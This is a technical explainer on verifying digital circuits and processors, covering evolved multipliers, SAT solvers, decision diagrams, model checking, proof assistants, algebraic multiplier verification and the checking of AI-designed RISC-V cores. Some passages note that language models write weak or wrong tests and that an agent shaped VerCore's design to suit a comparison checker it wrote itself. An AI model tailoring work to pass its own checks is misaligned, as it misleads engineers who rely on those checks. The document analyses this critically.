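The warnings by Vasicek and by Imamura and colleagues about partial truth tables concern circuits evolved from gates, so this result does not contradict them. The grammar for adders contained the + operator, so a correct adder needed only the expression "a + b + carry". The multiplier's grammar did not contain multiplication, but it offered a loop, addition and shifts, which are the parts of long multiplication. With such building blocks, most incorrect candidates fail on a large share of inputs.

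Fifty random tests would be weak evidence by themselves. Even if the tester drew them after the search ended, the rule of three would put the failure rate only below 6 per cent. The researchers got better evidence by setting the circuit width to 5 bits and testing the candidates exhaustively, which takes 1,024 input pairs for a multiplier. They could do this because the same code can describe a multiplier of any width, as Tetteh (2024) explains in *Automatic Design of Digital Circuits Using Grammatical Evolution and SystemVerilog*.

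This is a bounded exhaustive test, and it depends on the 64-bit version working the same way as the 5-bit one. That is plausible because the loop repeats the same steps for every bit, and the grammar has no large constants that would let a design treat bit 40 differently from bit 4. A proof would have to show that no design in the grammar can behave differently at larger widths.

Tetteh reports that the unsuccessful multipliers passed only the four corner cases and concludes that corner cases are as important as random ones. (The thesis counts 23 failed runs, but 23 of the 50 runs succeeded, which leaves 27.) The failures instead show that the four corner cases are very easy to pass, since three multiply by zero and the fourth multiplies by one. A design that omits the shifts, and so multiplies b by the number of 1s in a, would pass all four because 0 contains no 1s and 1 contains one. A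 random test would almost certainly expose it. Measuring what the corner cases contributed would require repeating the runs without them.

### When a language model writes the tests

Language models can write both code and tests, and their tests can reach high coverage without checking much. A test that runs every line but accepts any output has full line coverage. It is worse if a model takes the expected answers from the code. It might record the faulty absolute-value routine's one wrong answer as correct, and the test would then fail once someone fixed the routine. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that if the developer and the model both miss an edge case, the tests will pass and the code will still be wrong.

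Mutation testing can give a model a better target than coverage. In 2025, Foster and colleagues at Meta described a system that uses a language model to create mutants related to a chosen concern, such as privacy, and then write tests that detect them. They applied it to 10,795 classes of Android code and obtained 571 tests. In trials with the teams behind Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests it proposed, though they judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy.

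Models can also propose the rules for property-based testing. Maaz and colleagues, whose work *The Specification Spectrum* cites, had Claude infer rules from the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages and then search for inputs that broke them. Of the bug reports the researchers reviewed by hand, 56 per cent described real bugs, and they considered 32 per cent worth sending to the packages' maintainers. A broken rule can mean that the code is wrong or that the model inferred the wrong rule, so someone who knows the intended behaviour still has to decide which.

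## How does formal verification cover inputs that nobody can run?

Formal verification treats the inputs of a design as unknowns and reasons about all their possible values at once. A tool turns the design into a formula, or something similar, and looks for input values that would produce a wrong result. If the tool proves there are none, the design is correct for every input, provided the formula describes it accurately. Tools can check some circuits with thousands of inputs, but multipliers are hard for most of them.

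### Asking a solver for a difference

Equivalence checking means proving that two designs give the same output for every input. Suppose an engineer has a circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) and wants to replace it with a AND (b OR c), which uses one fewer gate. A program connects both circuits to the same three inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. The two circuits are equivalent if no input makes the miter output 1.

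The program then turns the miter into a Boolean formula. It gives each wire a variable and writes a few short conditions, called clauses, for each gate. An AND gate with inputs x1 and x2 and output y has three:

(y or not x1 or not x2), (not y or x1), (not y or x2)

The first clause makes y true when both inputs are true, and the other two make y false when either input is false. The whole formula has nine variables and 20 clauses, including one that sets the miter's output to 1. Each additional gate adds only a few clauses, whereas each additional input doubles the number of rows in the truth table.

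A SAT solver looks for values that satisfy every clause. It might go through these cases:

- If a = 0, both circuits output 0, so the miter outputs 0. This contradicts the clause that sets it to 1, so a must be 1.
- If a = 1 and b = 1, both circuits output 1, which is another contradiction, so b must be 0.
- If a = 1 and b = 0, both circuits output c, so neither value of c works.

No values are left to try, so the circuits are equivalent. The first case ruled out four of the eight input vectors. In a circuit with 64 inputs, a contradiction that depends on only ten of them rules out 2^54 input vectors at once. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, which helps them avoid repeating it.

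Now suppose the engineer had written a AND (b XOR c) by mistake. The circuits still agree when a = 0. When a = 1, the original outputs b OR c and the replacement outputs b XOR c, which differ only if b and c are both 1. The solver therefore returns a = b = c = 1, the only one of the eight input vectors that exposes the error. The engineer can confirm the error by running both circuits on that vector.

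For circuits with several outputs, the program XORs each pair of corresponding outputs and combines the results with an OR gate.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node stands for one input variable and has two outgoing edges, one to follow if the variable is 0 and one if it is 1. The path for any input vector ends at the function's value, 0 or 1.

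If a program takes the variables in a fixed order, merges identical parts and removes nodes whose edges both lead to the same node, every function has exactly one diagram. With the order a, b, c, the engineer's original circuit and the correct replacement both produce the same three-node diagram, while the faulty replacement produces a four-node one. Vasicek and Sekanina note that once the diagrams exist, checking equivalence usually means checking whether two pointers lead to the same node. They built a diagram of the miter to count a candidate's wrong outputs in the evolutionary search described earlier.

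The diagram can be hard to build because some functions need a very large one. A 30-input parity function needs only 59 nodes, although its truth table has over a billion rows. For other functions, the size depends heavily on the order of the variables. One such function takes 20 pairs of inputs and outputs 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are 1. If the order keeps each pair together, the diagram has 40 nodes. If all the first members come before all the second ones, it has about 2.1 million, because it has to distinguish every combination of the 20 first members before testing any second member. For multipliers, the diagram grows exponentially with the width of the numbers under any order.

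### Designs with memory

Model checking looks for any sequence of inputs that leads a design with memory into a state that violates a stated property. For VerCore, the processor that a language-model agent designed, one such property might be that the instruction right after a jump never writes to a register unless the program jumps to that instruction.

Bounded model checking makes k copies of the circuit, one for each clock cycle, and connects the memory outputs of each copy to the memory inputs of the next. This gives a larger circuit without memory, and a SAT solver can look for a violation in any of the k cycles. With 20 input bits per cycle and 50 cycles, a single formula covers all 2^1,000 input sequences, but the formula covers nothing after cycle 50. The faulty 32-bit counter described earlier, which sticks at its highest value, would pass a check of the first 50 cycles or even the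 first billion.

Induction removes this limit. The solver first proves that the property holds at reset. It then proves that whenever the property holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. Together, these proofs cover runs of any length. For the counter, the property could be that it always matches a correct reference counter. The second step covers every number the two might share, including 4,294,967,295. From there the reference returns to 0 and the faulty counter does not, so the solver finds the fault without working through four billion cycles.

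An induction can also fail for a correct design, because it covers states that the design never enters. The decimal counter described earlier, for example, would go from 12 to 13 if a disturbance put it at 12. A proof that the counter never shows 13 therefore fails at the second step, since 12 satisfies the property and the next number does not. The solution is to prove a stronger property, that the counter never exceeds 9. This holds at reset and after every step from a number between 0 and 9, and it rules out 13. For large designs, finding a suitable stronger property can take much of the effort, though some tools can search for one automatically.

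### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks proofs written by people, ordinary programs or language models. Its kernel, a small part of the software, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

Unlike a SAT solver, which works on a circuit of a particular size, a proof assistant can check a theorem about circuits of every size. For example, an adder passes a carry from each position to the next. At position i, it adds two input bits and the incoming carry, and produces a sum bit and an outgoing carry:

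a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_(i+1)

Eight cases confirm this equation. Now suppose that the first n positions are right, so that

A + B + c_0 = S + 2^n × c_n

where A, B and S are the numbers formed by the first n bits. Adding the next position, multiplied by 2^n, gives the same equation with n + 1 in place of n. The adder is therefore right for every width. The evolved 64-bit multipliers that Tetteh and colleagues tested exhaustively only at 5 bits would need a proof like this to carry the result over to 64.

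Each method leaves something for people to check:

| Method | What it proves | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Two circuits agree on every input | The reference circuit is right |
| Bounded model checking | No violation in the first k cycles | The properties, the starting state and any assumptions about the inputs |
| Induction | No violation ever | The same |
| Proof assistant | The stated theorem | The theorem describes the real design and what it should do |

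These methods also rely on software. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running it, but a claim that none exists depends on the solver being correct, unless the solver outputs a proof that a simpler program can check. The methods also normally assume that the gates behave as their logic diagram specifies, so none of them would have shown that Thompson's tone detector works at 43 °C.

### A solver inside an evolutionary search

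Evolving circuits against a complete truth table had stalled at about 20 inputs. Vasicek and Sekanina (2011) got past this limit by changing the task in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*. They took a working circuit from a conventional design tool and used Cartesian genetic programming to remove gates from it. A SAT solver compared each mutant with the original. A mutant that differed on any input got the worst possible score, and the others scored better the fewer gates they used.

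They measured the average time per candidate for parity circuits. The truth-table version tested many vectors at once and stopped at the first error:

| Inputs | Truth table | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.35 milliseconds |
| 16 | 0.27 milliseconds | 0.53 milliseconds |
| 18 | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.72 milliseconds |
| 24 | 139 milliseconds | 0.90 milliseconds |
| 32 | 57 seconds (estimated) | 1.3 milliseconds |

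The truth table was faster up to 16 inputs, but its time then rose steeply while the solver's hardly changed.

Vasicek and Sekanina also tried 11 standard benchmark circuits with 22 to 128 inputs. After 12 hours, the best of 100 runs had removed between 17 and 58 per cent of the gates, depending on the circuit. They give the average reduction as 37.8 per cent, but it works out at about 33 per cent from the final gate counts they list.

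A solver returns only yes or no, so a search cannot use it to judge which of two wrong circuits is closer to correct. The method therefore needs a working circuit to start from, and critics have objected that it cannot evolve one from scratch. Vasicek replies that conventional tools also start from a working design, which engineers can usually produce directly from the specification.

### Checking only what a mutation can affect

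A mutation usually changes one or two connections or gates, and it can affect only the outputs downstream. In *A Global Postsynthesis Optimization Method for Combinational Circuits*, Vasicek and Sekanina used this fact to shrink the formula. Their program follows the wires forward from the mutation to find the outputs it could change, then back to find the gates that feed those outputs. Gates that the parent and the mutant share go into the formula only once. In a small example, this reduces the miter from 17 gates to 8.

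The effect was largest for multipliers:

| Multiplier | Truth table | SAT solver, whole circuits | SAT solver, affected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 45 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 9-bit | 183 milliseconds | 1.8 seconds | 17 milliseconds |
| 10-bit | 901 milliseconds | 6.4 seconds | 44 milliseconds |
| 11-bit | not measured | 316 seconds | 88 milliseconds |

For multipliers of 8 to 10 bits, comparing whole circuits with the solver took longer than running every vector. The shortened check avoids most of that work because a mutant shares nearly all its gates with its parent. It would not help an engineer compare two multipliers with unrelated designs.

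Faster checks let the search try more candidates. After 12 hours, its best circuits had fewer gates than those from three commercial tools on 10 of the 11 benchmarks, though those tools ran with their standard settings.

### How many wrong circuits pass a random test?

Vasicek extended the method to larger circuits in 2015, in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*. He used 100 benchmark circuits, half of which had more than 50 inputs and more than 1,000 gates. The largest, a controller for an audio chip, had 2,176 inputs and 16,158 gates. A truth table for it would have 2^2176 rows, a number with 656 digits.

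He expected most mutants to be wrong on many inputs, so his program ran each one on random vectors first. If the mutant differed from its parent on any vector, the program discarded it. Only the candidates that passed went to the solver. The speed-up over using the solver every time is

1 / (t_sim / t_sat + σ)

where t_sim and t_sat are the times for the random test and the solver, and σ is the share of candidates that pass the random test. If the test takes a hundredth of the solver's time and 5 per cent of candidates pass, the search runs about 17 times as fast. If nearly all the candidates pass, the test saves almost nothing.

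For most circuits, fewer than 10 per cent of candidates passed a test on 64 vectors, but for five circuits, more than half passed even after as many as 2,048 vectors. Some of the candidates that passed were correct, but on average only about 0.5 per cent of all candidates were. Unless the five circuits had a far higher share of correct candidates, nearly all the candidates that passed must have been wrong on some input that the test did not include.

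Vasicek suspects that errors were masked in these circuits, meaning that later gates blocked a wrong signal on most inputs. An error on one input of an AND gate has no effect when the other input is 0. If enough gates lie between the mutation and the outputs, the error may reach the outputs on very few vectors. A mutant that is wrong on one vector in 100,000 has a 98 per cent chance of passing 2,048 random ones. These results come from real mutants in benchmark circuits, so errors too rare for a short random test also arise when nobody plants them.

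The program adjusted the number of random vectors during the run, and for most circuits the number settled below 1,024. For half of the circuits, the program ran more than 5.28 times as fast as with the solver alone, and for some it ran over 30 times as fast, but for the five difficult ones it was barely faster. In 15-minute runs, the combined method removed 34 per cent of the gates on average, compared with 21 per cent for the solver alone. Vasicek suggests storing the solver's counterexamples and using them to test later candidates, since a vector that exposed one wrong mutant may well expose another.

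The search still produced about 180 candidates for every acceptable one. Vasicek blames the blind mutations and considers this waste a more serious problem than the work of checking candidates.

### Why multipliers are hard

Equivalence checking is coNP-complete. A single input vector can prove that two circuits differ, but no known method gives a short, easily checked proof for every equivalent pair, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In practice, solvers handle many large circuits quickly because the two circuits being compared have a similar structure or the formula encoding the comparison breaks into manageable parts.

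SAT solvers have improved enormously on other problems over the past twenty years, but multipliers are an exception. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) cites a comparison on multiplier problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, in which Kissat, a leading modern solver, did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat.

Liew's paper gives part of the explanation. When a typical SAT solver concludes that no solution exists, its steps amount to a proof that uses only one rule, resolution. The rule derives (A or B) from the clauses (A or x) and (B or not x), because x cannot be both true and false. The solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, so improving its strategy will not help if that proof is enormous.

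In 2016, Biere conjectured that even proving xy = yx for multiplier circuits would take an exponentially long resolution proof. Beame and Liew later disproved this by constructing proofs whose length grows roughly as n^6 × log n for n-bit numbers. For 64 bits, that is still about 400 billion steps, ignoring constant factors, and solvers did not find these proofs in experiments.

Liew has now proved that associativity, (xy)z = x(yz), does require exponentially long resolution proofs, with a length of at least

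2^(c × (n / log n)^(1/4))

for some constant c. The result covers the standard ways of turning multiplication into clauses. The fourth root makes the bound grow slowly, so it has little to say about 64-bit numbers in particular. It also concerns associativity and does not prove that comparing two ordinary multipliers must take exponential time. But it does rule out the hope that better search strategies alone will make SAT solvers good at multiplication in general. Major solvers for computer arithmetic already try to avoid the problem by rearranging products into a standard form before the SAT solver sees them.

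### Treating gates as polynomials

Algebra suits multipliers better because it can work with whole numbers instead of separate bits. If 0 and 1 are treated as ordinary numbers, x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, x OR y is x + y − xy, and x XOR y is x + y − 2xy. A program writes the specification as an expression that should equal zero. It then replaces each output with the polynomial for the gate that produces it, and works back through the circuit until only inputs remain. It can simplify x^2 to x because every variable is 0 or 1, and the circuit is correct if all the terms cancel.

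The one-bit adder is a small example. Its sum s and carry c should satisfy

2c + s − a − b = 0

The carry is a AND b, or ab, and the sum is a XOR b, or a + b − 2ab. Substituting them gives

2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − a − b = 0

so the adder is right for all inputs. If a mutation turns the XOR gate into an OR gate, the sum becomes a + b − ab and the expression simplifies to ab. This is nonzero only when a and b are both 1, which is the one input that the mutant gets wrong.

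For an n-bit multiplier, the expression is the output minus the product of the two inputs:

Σ 2^i s_i − (Σ 2^i a_i) × (Σ 2^i b_i)

The terms should all cancel in the end, but millions may appear along the way. Much of the research is about keeping the intermediate polynomials small. Some tools look for adders inside the circuit and replace each with a single equation. Others choose the order of substitutions as they go and undo any that make the polynomial grow too much.

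Multipliers usually end with an adder that combines the last two rows of partial results. Fast versions of this adder work out many carries at once, which makes them especially hard to verify with algebraic methods. Some tools therefore replace the fast adder with a simple one and use a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent. SAT solvers can handle adders much more easily than multipliers.

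A method from 2025 guesses simple equations between wires. It samples values from part of the circuit and uses linear algebra to find equations that fit all the samples. Because the samples are only a partial test, it then uses a SAT solver to try to prove each equation. If an equation is false, the solver returns a counterexample, which improves the next guess.

### Where multiplier verification stands in 2026

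*Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) improves this method with a tool called TalisMan2.0. The expression for a 64-bit multiplier contains coefficients as large as 2^127, which slow the computation down. TalisMan2.0 avoids them by repeating the calculation modulo several different 16-bit primes. The expression's absolute value is always below 2^128, so if it is zero modulo enough primes that their product exceeds this limit, it must be zero. Eight primes are enough for 64 bits, and the calculations can run in parallel.

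The tool verified all 207 multipliers in the benchmark within 300 seconds each. Most were 64-bit designs with 38,000 to 52,000 gates, and a few had 128-bit inputs. The five other tools in the comparison each failed on some multipliers.

The result depends on which multipliers a benchmark includes. In 192 of the 207, the main parts were easy to tell apart, and design software had rearranged the gates in only the other 15. *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) tested many more rearranged circuits. Its tool verified all 310 of the original 64-bit multipliers, but only 277 after one standard optimisation program had reworked the gates and 222 after another. AMulet, a well-known older tool, verified 243 of the originals, but only 23 and 7 of the reworked versions. The optimised circuits still computed the same products, but their adders were harder to find. Neither benchmark includes a multiplier evolved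 from gates, which might have no recognisable adders at all.

Verification tools can contain mistakes. Li and colleagues found that another tool, RevSCA, rejected some correct multipliers because its search for adders sometimes changed the circuit's logic. AMulet occasionally replaced the final adder incorrectly. Both errors can make a correct design look wrong, but a similar error could let a faulty design pass.

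In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) reduced this risk by using the proof assistant Lean to check the results. Earlier tools could write separate proofs for the algebra and for the solver's part, and other programs could check each one. But nothing guaranteed that the two proofs were about the same circuit, or that it was the circuit in the engineer's file, so a translation error could produce a valid proof about the wrong design.

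In this system, Lean reads the circuit file and derives the equations and clauses that the proofs should start from. The verification tools supply the proofs, and Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if any is wrong. The result is one theorem stating that the circuit in the file multiplies its two inputs correctly.

They proved this theorem for all 192 of the 64-bit multipliers with clearly separated parts, and Lean took less than seven minutes to check each one. Testing every input of just one of these multipliers, at a billion inputs a second, would take about 10^22 years.

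The theorem still depends on someone telling Lean correctly which wires carry the bits of each number, and on the code that reads the file interpreting the format correctly. The final calculation is also too large for Lean's kernel, which ran out of memory on a 2-bit multiplier. Lean runs it as compiled code instead, so the theorem depends on the compiler too.

### Keeping only the designs that are quick to check

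An engineer verifying a given multiplier has to work with its structure, but a search can choose another candidate if one is hard to verify. Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020) used this freedom in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* to evolve approximate circuits, which may make small errors.

To check a candidate circuit, Češka and colleagues' program subtracts its output from the exact result and compares the size of the difference with an agreed limit. A SAT solver then looks for any input that makes the difference exceed the limit. The team noticed that very similar circuits could take very different times to check. The solver needed less than a second for some 16-bit approximate multipliers and several minutes for others. If the search accepted a candidate that was slow to check as a parent, its offspring tended to be slow to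 check too, and the run could stall.

They therefore limited how many times the solver could backtrack (give up a partial assignment and try another). Any candidate the solver could not decide within the limit got the worst score, even though it might have been acceptable. This steers the search towards circuits that are easy to verify. Earlier experiments had compared limits of 20,000 and 160,000 backtracks with no limit. The 20,000 limit produced the best circuits for a wide range of problems because the search could try more candidates.

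A limit that is too low rejects almost every change, so the newer version adjusts it during the run. It keeps the limit low while the search is making progress and raises it when improvements become rare.

According to Češka and colleagues, exhaustive simulation of approximate circuits becomes impractical above about 12 bits per number, and earlier formal methods had not got further with multipliers. Their own search produced approximate multipliers for 32-bit numbers in hours, with a proven limit on the worst error. It may discard better circuits because their proofs are too long. That can be a good trade-off for a machine-generated design, since nobody has a reason to prefer one unfamiliar arrangement of gates to another.

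### The Pentium bug and Intel's proofs

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it got some divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The processor looked up each digit of the quotient in a table, and five of the entries it could use contained 0 by mistake. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions, and set aside 475 million dollars, mainly to replace the chips.

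Each division takes two 64-bit floating-point numbers, or 128 bits of input, so testing every division was impossible. A billion random tests a second would have found the error in about nine seconds on average, but designers want to find errors before they have a chip to run. A simulator running 10,000 cycles a second, with about 40 cycles for each division, would have taken more than a year on average.

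An inductive proof suits this kind of circuit because the processor divides by repeating one step, as in long division, and the remainder has to stay within certain limits each time. To prove that it does, a tool considers a single step from every remainder and divisor within the limits. With the faulty table, the proof fails at the wrong entries, however rarely a real calculation uses them.

According to McLellan's *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit, which handles fractions, in 1996. For years, these proofs mostly supplemented ordinary testing. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues reported that formal verification had become the main method for checking the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out all the elementary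 operations into which the processor breaks its instructions. The team dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely.

Intel's engineers mainly used symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit with variables in place of some or all of the 0s and 1s. Each wire then carries a formula, and one run covers every value of the variables. The team applied it to the cluster's arithmetic, control logic and stored state. Their report covers only one part of the processor and comes from the manufacturer itself, but it shows that Intel was willing to rely on proof instead of testing for a commercial product.

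Correct arithmetic was not enough to make processors secure. McLellan describes how researchers later discovered Spectre and related weaknesses, which had been in modern processors for about 20 years. To save time, these processors carry out some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it does not. The discarded work can still change how long later memory accesses take, and an attacker can use those times to work out secret data. A proof that every instruction produces the right result does not rule out this attack, because the attack relies on timing.

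## How are processors designed by AI checked?

Designers check AI-made processors mainly by co-simulation. They run the same programs on a simulation of the new processor and on a trusted reference simulator, and compare the two step by step. This finds common mistakes quickly, but the programs test only a tiny part of the processor's possible behaviour. Formal verification can cover every short sequence of instructions. Researchers have started to apply it to AI-made hardware, though mostly to single modules and to changes in existing designs.

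### A processor learned from examples

The 2023 processor that a program learned from examples uses RISC-V, an open standard that defines a set of processor instructions. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* explains that the researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences treated the processor's memory as extra inputs and outputs, which turned the problem into learning one large combinational circuit. The circuit's 1,798 input bits include the current instruction, incoming data and the contents of the registers. Its 1,826 output bits include the registers' next contents. A truth table for this circuit would have 2^1798 rows, a number with 542 digits.

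Some of the examples were random inputs, for which an existing simulator or processor can supply the right outputs. Others came from older test programs.

The program stored what it learned in a binary speculation diagram. This resembles a binary decision diagram, but the program has no formula to build it from, so it guesses from samples. For each output bit, it works like this:

1. Sample some inputs and look up the correct outputs.
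2. If every output is 0, replace this part of the diagram with the constant 0. If every output is 1, use the constant 1.
3. Otherwise, choose an input bit, make one branch for each of its values, and repeat the process in both branches.

Splitting on an input bit introduces no error, because any function can be written as one case for 0 and another for 1. The program can introduce errors when it decides that a branch is constant or when, to keep the diagram small, it merges two branches whose outputs agree on every sample. With merging and a careful choice of input bits, an 8-bit adder takes 139 nodes instead of about 65,536.

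The program can guess wrong, as with the 30-input AND mentioned earlier. That function outputs 1 for only one input vector, and a million random samples have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, so the program would almost certainly replace the function with the constant 0.

Random inputs rarely test some processor functions. For example, one RISC-V instruction jumps if two 32-bit registers hold the same number, and two random 32-bit numbers match only about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real programs often compare equal numbers, so the older test programs supply cases that random inputs would miss. The method requires the diagram to be right on every example it was given.

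The finished circuit has more than four million gates. The researchers tried it on FPGAs and sent it to a manufacturer in December 2021. The chip runs at 300 MHz and ran Linux and a set of standard benchmark programs.

### What the accuracy figure means

The paper gives the circuit's accuracy as more than 99.99999999999 per cent. That figure comes from Intel's work on the Pentium 4, in which Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each. One error in those 10^13 instructions would correspond to this accuracy. The paper does not report how many tests the learned processor itself passed.

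If the figure is right, the circuit makes one error in 10^13 evaluations. At one evaluation per clock cycle, a 300 MHz chip would make an error about once every nine hours, assuming its inputs resemble the samples. A program that relies on a rarely sampled case could fail much more often.

Even 10^13 tests without a failure would not establish that rate. By the rule of three, they would show only that the error rate is below 3 × 10^−13, with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows an error every three hours.

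The paper also proves a bound on the errors that come from merging. If the program draws K samples for each comparison and merges in T stages, the probability that the error rate exceeds δ is at most

T / (Kδ)

The researchers used at most a million samples per node. With a million samples, the bound puts the error rate for a single stage below 2 × 10^−5 with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering the bound to 10^−13 would require 2 × 10^14 samples. The theorem shows that the error approaches zero as the number of samples grows, but it does not support the accuracy figure at the researchers' sample sizes.

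Running Linux is better evidence that the chip works, because the chip performs billions of operations every minute and many kinds of wrong result would soon crash the system. The commonly used instructions therefore probably work, but this is weak evidence that the chip handles rare combinations of values correctly.

According to the paper, formal methods could not solve the learning problem because they need a formal specification and the researchers had only examples. That does not rule out using formal methods to check the finished circuit. The team had a human-designed processor whose internal registers behaved identically, so it could have tried equivalence checking on the two. The paper reports no such check, and a solver might not have been able to handle circuits of this size.

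In 2025, the same institute described a successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, which can execute several instructions at once. The researchers reported performance close to that of Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012. The institute's *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) uses a language model to write modules of an existing RISC-V processor, so each module can be compared with a human-written original.

### VerCore and the reference simulator

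The start-up Verkor took a different approach with VerCore in March 2026. Its agent wrote the processor in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, so people can read the design. VerCore executes RISC-V's 40 basic instructions and four kinds of multiplication. It processes each instruction in five stages, with up to five in progress at once.

The agent first wrote a test bench (code that feeds in inputs and checks the outputs) for each module and corrected the module until it passed. It then put the modules together and ran whole programs on both VerCore and the Spike simulator. As Krishna and colleagues describe, the test compared register contents and every exchange with memory. The programs included MD5, which computes a kind of checksum, and CoreMark, a standard speed test for small processors.

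The comparison caught the jump error described earlier. The program jumped from address 2008 to address 2020 (in hexadecimal). VerCore should then have written 3224 to register 2, as Spike did. Instead it wrote 300c to register 5, because it also executed the instruction at address 200c. The agent wrote a short script to find the first write that differed, then traced the signals back to the pipeline flush, the logic that should have discarded the instruction at 200c.

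Comparing every step made the cause much easier to find, because a wrong checksum at the end of MD5 would have shown that an error had occurred but not where it began. This bug was also easy to trigger, since it could appear in almost any program with a jump.

### What the test programs leave out

CoreMark repeats a few small tasks thousands of times, so a long run may contain few new situations. VerCore's five stages can hold about 165 million sequences of its 44 instructions. This number does not include which registers the instructions share, what values they use or when a multiplication makes the others wait. The tests could easily miss an error that occurs only when several of these conditions coincide. Functional coverage figures would show which combinations the tests reached, but Krishna and colleagues report none.

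The agent also wrote its own test benches. If it misunderstood what a module should do, it could make the same mistake in the module and in the test. Spike reduces this risk because other people wrote it. But the agent wrote the code that compares the processor with Spike, and it adjusted the design to suit that code. In RISC-V, register 0 always contains 0, and the agent's plan blocks writes to it partly to keep them out of the comparison. This change is harmless, but other changes made to satisfy a checker can hide real errors.

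A language model can write a wrong test for a correct design. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a model that wrote a circuit and its test bench, but put a wrong expected value in the test bench. After the model corrected that value, the unchanged circuit passed all 132 checks.

In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) spent $9.80 on publicly available Claude models to produce similar processors without a multiplier. They passed all 40 tests from a standard RISC-V collection, both as Verilog and as finished layouts. The comparisons were narrower than VerCore's. For the first processor, Hsu compared only the number of instructions executed with Spike's count, and found the same difference of 4,991 in every test. For the later ones, Hsu compared the order of the completed instructions but not the values they computed. The standard tests check many of those values,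 but an error in a value that no test checks could go undetected. Hsu did no formal equivalence check but suggests one as a next step.

Some faults appear only after a long run. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, agents compared each completed instruction with a reference model written in Python. They also tried changing how the processor predicts jumps. The new version was faster over 10 rounds of CoreMark but took 10 per cent more cycles over 8,000 rounds. At round 238, a predictor entered a state it could not leave, which repeatedly delayed later instructions. This fault affected speed, but errors in results can build up in the same way.

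The team found the slowdown by running the processor on an FPGA. For the final design, simulating 8,000 rounds took 3.9 hours, while the FPGA evaluation took 25 minutes, most of it spent preparing the design for the FPGA. An FPGA can run far longer tests in the same time, but the processor's internal signals are harder to see, so the agents went back to simulation to find the cause of the slowdown.

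Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* notes that nobody has manufactured VerCore and that its layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The article also says that no AI-designed chip has been manufactured, but the Chinese processor has.

Human teams also miss errors, even with far more testing. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of chip projects got a production-ready chip from the first manufacturing run, down from 24 per cent two years earlier. Logic errors were the most common reason for a redesign, although problems with timing, power and analogue circuits also caused some. No comparable figure exists for AI-designed chips, because factories have made so few of them.

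### Letting a solver choose the program

A free tool called riscv-formal checks a processor without test programs. The designer adds outputs that report each completed instruction, the register values it read and wrote, its address and the address of the next instruction. The tool contains a rule for each RISC-V instruction. The rule for addition, for example, is that the reported result must equal the sum of the two reported inputs, keeping only the lowest 32 bits.

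Further rules cover how instructions relate to each other. Each instruction's address must match the next address given by the previous instruction, and reading a register must return the last value written to it. A solver then looks for any sequence of instructions that breaks a rule within a chosen number of clock cycles. There are 2^640 possible sequences of twenty 32-bit instructions.

This would have exposed VerCore's jump error. The jump would report 2020 as the next address, but the next completed instruction would report its own address as 200c. Nobody would have needed to write a program containing a jump, because the solver chooses the instructions.

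Most of these checks are a form of bounded model checking, so they can't find a fault that first appears after hundreds of rounds of CoreMark. Multipliers are also too hard for the solver, so users normally replace multiplication with a simpler operation during the check and verify the multiplier separately.

*LACE* (2026) uses riscv-formal to check new instructions that language models add to RISC-V processors. riscv-formal does not require a simulator or compiler that supports the new instruction. Existing simulators do not support it, and if a model also extends a simulator to serve as the reference, that simulator may contain errors of its own. Ordinary compilers will not produce programs that use the instruction. Someone still has to state correctly what the instruction should do, and according to the paper, the method may require too much computation for high-performance processors.

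Formal checks can also screen an agent's design changes. *When the Agent Designs the Chip* (AI Beat, 2026) describes auto-arch-tournament, a project in which a language-model agent proposed 73 changes to a RISC-V processor. The project accepted a change only if it passed formal verification. The 10 successful changes raised the CoreMark result by 92 per cent in under 10 hours. AI Beat says that building the checks is the hard part, and that it is unclear whether the approach would work for out-of-order processors or complex memory systems.

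Work on existing processor designs suggests what may become possible for those designed by AI. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) uses the Rocq proof assistant to prove that an arithmetic unit correctly performs all of RISC-V's integer operations between registers. RTLPrecheck's *BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026) reports that the tool automatically proved 1,732 of 1,784 properties of a large processor. In 17 seconds, it also found a planted bug that makes the processor hang if an exception and a wrongly predicted jump arrive in the same cycle, which ordinary simulation would rarely produce. These figures come from the tool's own website, and many of the properties concern internal signals rather than the results of instructions.

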